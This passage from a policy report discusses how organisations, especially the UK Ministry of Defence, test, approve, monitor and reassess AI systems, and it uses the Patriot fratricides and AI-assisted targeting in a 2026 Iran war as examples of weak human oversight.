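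### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who don't do the job being studied. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tested doctors, but there were only 20 in each group and the patients were fictional. Jabbour and colleagues tested more clinicians, who also knew that their mistakes would harm no one.

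In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) tried to put participants under pressure. Fifty-two people diagnosed a made-up bone disease in pictures of cartoon-like creatures, with help from an AI that was right on 28 of the 40 pictures. One group read that the disease was life-threatening and that they would lose a £4.50 bonus if they were not accurate enough. The other group read that the disease was mild, and had a £1.50 bonus and a lower accuracy target.

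People in the high-stakes group took longer to decide, but they were no more accurate and followed more wrong advice. People who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it, but only in the low-stakes group. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may defer to the AI because they doubt themselves or want to share the responsibility. Both groups reported about the same trust in the AI, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the difference.

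The risk of losing a few pounds in an experiment is a poor substitute for the risk of a wrongful attack or a patient's death. Experts may resist pressure better because they know the task, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results give some support for this. But experts may also be tired, have a commander waiting for an answer, or know that a colleague got into trouble for overriding the system. The experiments don't show whether expertise outweighs these other influences.

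AI errors are also far more common in laboratory tasks than in most systems in use. The AI was wrong in a quarter of Mishra and colleagues' cases and in about half of the aircraft trials, while an analyst with a good detector might see one wrong flag a week. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who catches 30% of errors in a test may therefore catch a smaller share on an ordinary shift.

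An organisation has to test operators at work to find out how well they understand a model. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software adds fake images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. An armed force could insert old footage with known answers into an analyst's normal feed and record which errors the analyst catches. It would need a reliable way to remove each test clip as soon as the analyst has decided, because otherwise the clip could reach somebody with the power to order an attack.

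## Approving a system and keeping the approval valid

The risk owner decides whether to allow a system's use, based on evidence from the people who chose the model, tested it and trained its operators. Under the UK's 2022 principle, the audit must satisfy the people responsible, but a risk owner who is short of time, or whose career depends on delivering the system, may be too easily satisfied by a 95% success rate and a good demonstration.

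### What should satisfy a risk owner

The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive doesn't set a standard either. It requires confidence in a system to match the reliance people place on it, but the ministry declines to provide a scale and leaves risk owners to judge whether the evidence is adequate. Yorke found a similar gap across 37 UK and EU documents on AI assurance, so the problem isn't limited to defence.

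An approval should rest on evidence that could have led to a refusal. Before seeing any results, the risk owner should write down what would make them refuse, such as more than 10 wrong flags per 100 lorries in any permitted condition. Afterwards, they should be able to explain, without the developers' help, which use they are approving, how many errors of each kind to expect and what nobody has tested. A sceptical colleague with the same documents and no stake in the project should be able to reach the same decision.

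The evidence often comes in an assurance case, a document that uses test results to support a claim about the system. Suppose the claim is that the detector wrongly flags fewer than 10% of lorries with long loads at midday in clear summer weather. Testers found 2 wrong flags among 100 such lorries. The true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%, which is still below 10%, so the evidence supports the claim. It doesn't support the broader claim that the detector works "in summer" unless we assume that the detector works as well in the evening as at midday. The risk owner should therefore ask for the assumptions behind each claim as well as the results.

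Powell and Oswald (2024) make the assurance case the central document in their proposal for UK national security, but warn that reviewing it can easily become "a rubber-stamping exercise". Risk owners also have to know which controls are missing. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that American policy often contains suitable controls for AI, but the guidance that programme staff follow doesn't consistently include them. Officials who don't know to ask for them may rely on whatever the contractor proposes.

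The questions in this table should help a risk owner find such gaps:

| Evidence to ask for | Question | Gap it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| The decision the system supports, and how well staff make it now | What happens if I refuse? | Nobody has measured how staff do without the system |
| Results for each condition, with sample sizes | Which likely conditions have no results? | Testers used only summer footage |
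| How testers established the right answers | Who chose the cases, and do they gain if the system passes? | The supplier picked the footage |
| Experiments on what the outputs depend on | What changed the output that shouldn't have? | Nobody added snow to a picture |
| The list of failure modes | Which failures would the operator not see? | No one has the job of warning the operator |
| The operators' test results | What share of wrong outputs did they catch at working speed? | The human check exists only on paper |
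| The monitoring plan | Who can switch the system off tonight, and what would staff use instead? | Nobody has the authority, or there is no fallback |
| The version tested | Is this the version we will install? | The supplier has updated the model since |

The risk owner should put some of these questions directly to a tester and an operator, without the project's leader present. The question about refusing matters because the directive allows a team to argue that the AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. That standard is fair only if someone has also tested the people.

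### Approval levels in UK defence

Under the directive, every use of AI gets an ethical risk rating that combines the likelihood and the severity of harm. The rating determines who has to approve it:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the Ministry's most senior officials, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
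| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

A cheap project can therefore need a minister's approval if it is ethically risky enough. This is sensible, since the cost of software is a poor guide to the harm it could do.

However, the rating uses the residual risk, the risk that remains if all controls work as intended. Suppose 50 of the detector's 1,000 flags are wrong. If the team assumes that analysts will catch 90% of these mistakes, only 5 remain. If analysts catch 30%, as in the earlier test, 35 remain. An untested assumption about analysts could give the system a lower risk rating and send it to a more junior official. The risk owner should count a human check as a control only at the rate operators have achieved in a test.

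The directive also requires the team to safely halt a system's development or use if the system presents unacceptable ethical risks, for example because it is causing severe harm. The halt lasts until the team can manage the risks. If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until somebody at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

This is one of the firmest rules in the directive, but staff can apply it only if they know the bounds. The officer on duty has a clear reason to act if the bound is "no more than 10 wrong flags per 100 lorries", but not if it is "acceptable performance". The officer also needs the authority to stop the system without first finding the person who approved it.

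### What the Ministry found when it reviewed itself

Each organisation within the UK Ministry of Defence appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, who oversees its compliance with the policy and submits a yearly statement. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry's summary of the statements from the directive's first year, describes its work on responsible AI as at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but every officer reported a need for more suitably qualified and experienced staff, which the review calls the most significant challenge. Work to turn the policy into guidance for specific uses was unfinished. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and some lacked the experience to judge what suppliers were offering.

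The review is fairly candid, but it is a self-assessment. It concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, without reporting how many systems the Ministry has approved, refused or withdrawn. Those figures would show whether the Ministry ever refuses a system.

Outside assessors describe similar gaps. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight difficulties in applying the directive, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate. Thomas reports that the Ministry doesn't centrally track the use of AI in policy documents. The directive requires products made with AI to be labelled as such, but without a central record it is hard to find every affected document when someone discovers a fault in a model.

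Faster buying will leave less time to fill these gaps. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a three-month route for buying software and AI that opened in April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken 6.5 years to award on average. CSIS wants the Defence AI Centre to publish the minimum evidence required at each risk level. A published minimum would make it harder for a lenient official to approve a weak case, provided that officials treat it as a starting point.

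The UK Ministry of Defence is revising its policy, but CSIS still treats the 2024 directive as in force. The directive is meant to be reviewed at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. The Ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record outside advisers' suggestions that the new version cover AI agents, the ethical risks of not using AI, and ways for people to disagree with a machine.

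### Watching the error rate

A system can get worse after approval, so the directive requires staff to monitor its performance "at an appropriate rate". Suppose the government office from the earlier example approved its document sorter at an error rate of 2%. Each week, staff sort 200 randomly chosen documents by hand and compare the results with the model's. They expect 4 errors, but the number will vary by chance. If the true rate is still 2%, the probability of exactly k errors is

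P(k) = C(200, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from 200. Adding up the probabilities for 10 errors and above gives about 0.7%. An office that investigates whenever it finds 10 or more errors will therefore have a false alarm about once every two and a half years.

A limit that rarely causes false alarms can also miss real problems:

| Limit | Weeks with an alarm if the rate is still 2% | Weeks with an alarm if the rate has doubled to 4% |
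|---|---|---|
| 8 or more errors | 4.9% | 55% |
| 10 or more errors | 0.7% | 28% |
| 12 or more errors | 0.1% | 11% |

With a limit of 10, the office would take three or four weeks on average to notice that the error rate had doubled. It can improve on this by also totaling the errors for every four weeks. It expects 16 errors in 800 documents, and 27 or more would occur by chance in under 1% of four-week periods. If the rate had doubled, the total would reach 27 in more than 80% of those periods.

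Overall counts can still hide a problem that affects only some documents. Suppose a new form makes up 10 of the 200 documents each week, and the model sends 30% of these forms to the wrong team. The expected number of errors rises only from 4 to about 7, so most weeks will pass without an alarm. If the office counts the new forms separately, it will typically find 3 errors in 10. If the true error rate were 2%, a result like this would occur less than once in 1,000 weeks.

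One serious failure may be reason enough to act. If the model sends a flood warning to the wrong team and nobody sees it in time, the office should investigate at once, even if that was the week's only error.

Monitoring the vehicle detector is harder because the analyst may never learn what a vehicle actually was, but the team can still monitor the inputs. The directive requires staff to check that the operating environment stays within the system's limits, which they can do by recording the camera, weather and time of day for each picture. If 15% of this week's pictures show snow and testers never approved the detector for snow, the team can restrict its use without waiting for a mistake.

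### When to reopen an approval

The risk owner should set the conditions for a review at the time of approval, when nobody yet has an awkward result to explain away. The list might include:

- an error count above the limit, or a single failure that causes serious harm;
- new conditions, such as a different camera, region, group of patients or enemy tactic;
- a new use, for instance if a tool for choosing which vehicles to examine starts to supply evidence for attacks;
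- a change in how people work, such as operators who almost never override the system or have much less time for each case;
- any change to the model, its data or the software around it;
- a fixed date, in case nobody notices the other changes.

CSIS recommends that contracts name the person who decides whether to retrain a model and state the conditions that require a decision, such as falling performance or incident reports from operators. It also recommends that contracts fund monitoring throughout a system's life, because buyers too often treat monitoring as optional. Incident reports may be unreliable, since a month without them may mean that operators have stopped reporting problems. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that institutions can pressure people not to challenge a system's mistakes.

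A model update reopens the approval because the risk owner approved a particular version based on its tests. Even an update that improves average performance can cause new harm. Suppose the old version of the office's document sorter got 60 of the 3,000 test documents wrong. The new version corrects 40 of those errors but makes 25 new ones, so the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. But more than half of the new version's errors are on documents that the old version sorted correctly. If these include flood warnings, the office may be better off with the old version.

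For this reason, the directive requires teams to test both the existing and the new behaviour of an updated model. It also requires risk owners to understand the risks of a retrained model before anyone uses it. American policy is less specific. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* notes that US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons doesn't define how substantial an update has to be before a system must be validated again.

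A full review after every update may not finish before the next update arrives. CSIS suggests a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on new data from the same operating conditions, and a full review for changes to the model's design, its conditions of use or its risks. This is practical, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects, since retraining alone can introduce a new shortcut. Even the faster route should include the old test cases, every known failure, a fresh sample and a short test of the operators. Until the new version passes, staff can keep using the approved one.

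### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a missile hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In both cases, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile.

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. The system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, using broad criteria that covered many such missiles around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's equipment for identifying it as friendly had probably failed. The battery's crew lacked the communications to get a wider picture of the airspace, and they had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the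 system.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot missile system's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks. But in the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and there were only nine engagements with ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low rate of misclassification was dangerous.

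Patriot's classifier followed rules written by engineers, so it was not opaque in the way a neural network is. The crew still lacked functional understanding, because they didn't know when the classification was likely to be wrong and had little means of checking it. Switching the batteries off would have removed troops' protection from real missiles, so an approval for such a system should include a restricted way of operating it, such as requiring confirmation from a second source before firing at anything that could be an aircraft.

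### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The US used AI to help choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and which ran Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets much faster than was possible a few years earlier. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using AI tools to sort through data and said people always make the final decision on what to shoot.

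The role of AI in the deadly strike on a school in the city of Minab is much less certain. Cole and Wilkinson write that the strike allegedly involved out-of-date data and that an algorithm reportedly identified the target. They also cite a United Nations fact-finding mission, which had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a potential war crime. Soon after the strike, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth said that the military was investigating and never targets civilians. Neither statement establishes whether an algorithm chose the school.

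If old data did cause the strike, a person working from an old list could have made the same mistake without AI. But AI can make the mistake harder to catch by producing targets faster than people can check them. Ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day have 48 minutes per target if they receive 100 targets a day, but less than five minutes if they receive 1,000. Every target would still have a human approval on file, even if the reviewers didn't have time to find out that a building had become a school.

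In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. Summers argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their current model of oversight at machine speed, and should redesign it and agree which judgements should stay with humans. British practice already separates two of these judgements, with a legal adviser considering whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considering whether it would be wise.

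Risk owners can act on this by approving a workload along with the software. For a targeting system, they could set a maximum number of targets per reviewer and a maximum age for the data, and have the system hold back any target that would break either limit. The limits would slow the system, which commanders may resist in a war. But if commanders lift them, the human check they described to the risk owner no longer exists, and they should have to seek approval again.

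### Who answers for a failure

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, compared 41 policies on government algorithms with research on how people use such tools. Green found that people were mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expected of them. Green concluded that requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because it creates a false sense of security and legitimises flawed algorithms. An agency can point to the person checking the outputs instead of fixing or abandoning the system.

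Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and the evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm. The demand for evidence follows from the experiments on automation bias, and it would correct the weakness in the Ministry's risk ratings. Public review is harder for a targeting system because it could reveal the system's weaknesses to an enemy, but security-cleared reviewers from outside the project could do some of the same work.

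Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that an operator with little control over an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure and so protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside.

The Patriot crew could easily have taken the blame. They fired the missile, but they had not written the classification criteria, designed their own training or sent the battery out without proper communications. An investigation that stopped at the person who fired would have left the problems with the criteria, training and communications in place for the next crew.

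Organisations should still hold individuals responsible for AI. If no named person has to sign the approval, nobody has a strong reason to ask awkward questions or refuse. People harmed by the system would also have nobody to complain to, and each team could blame another. The Ministry of Defence's directive sensibly spreads responsibility beyond the operator. It requires those in charge to identify who answers for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data.

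Suppose the detector mislabels a lorry carrying pipes in the snow and somebody attacks it. The engineer is responsible for failing to test whether snow changes the score, and the risk owner for approving winter use without winter test results. The commander is responsible for giving the analyst two minutes instead of ten. The analyst is responsible for ignoring an instruction to wait for another sensor, but only if another sensor was available and the analyst was free to wait. An organisation should hold people responsible only for what they had the knowledge, time and authority to prevent. If nobody has all three for a foreseeable failure, the risk owner should withhold approval until somebody does.
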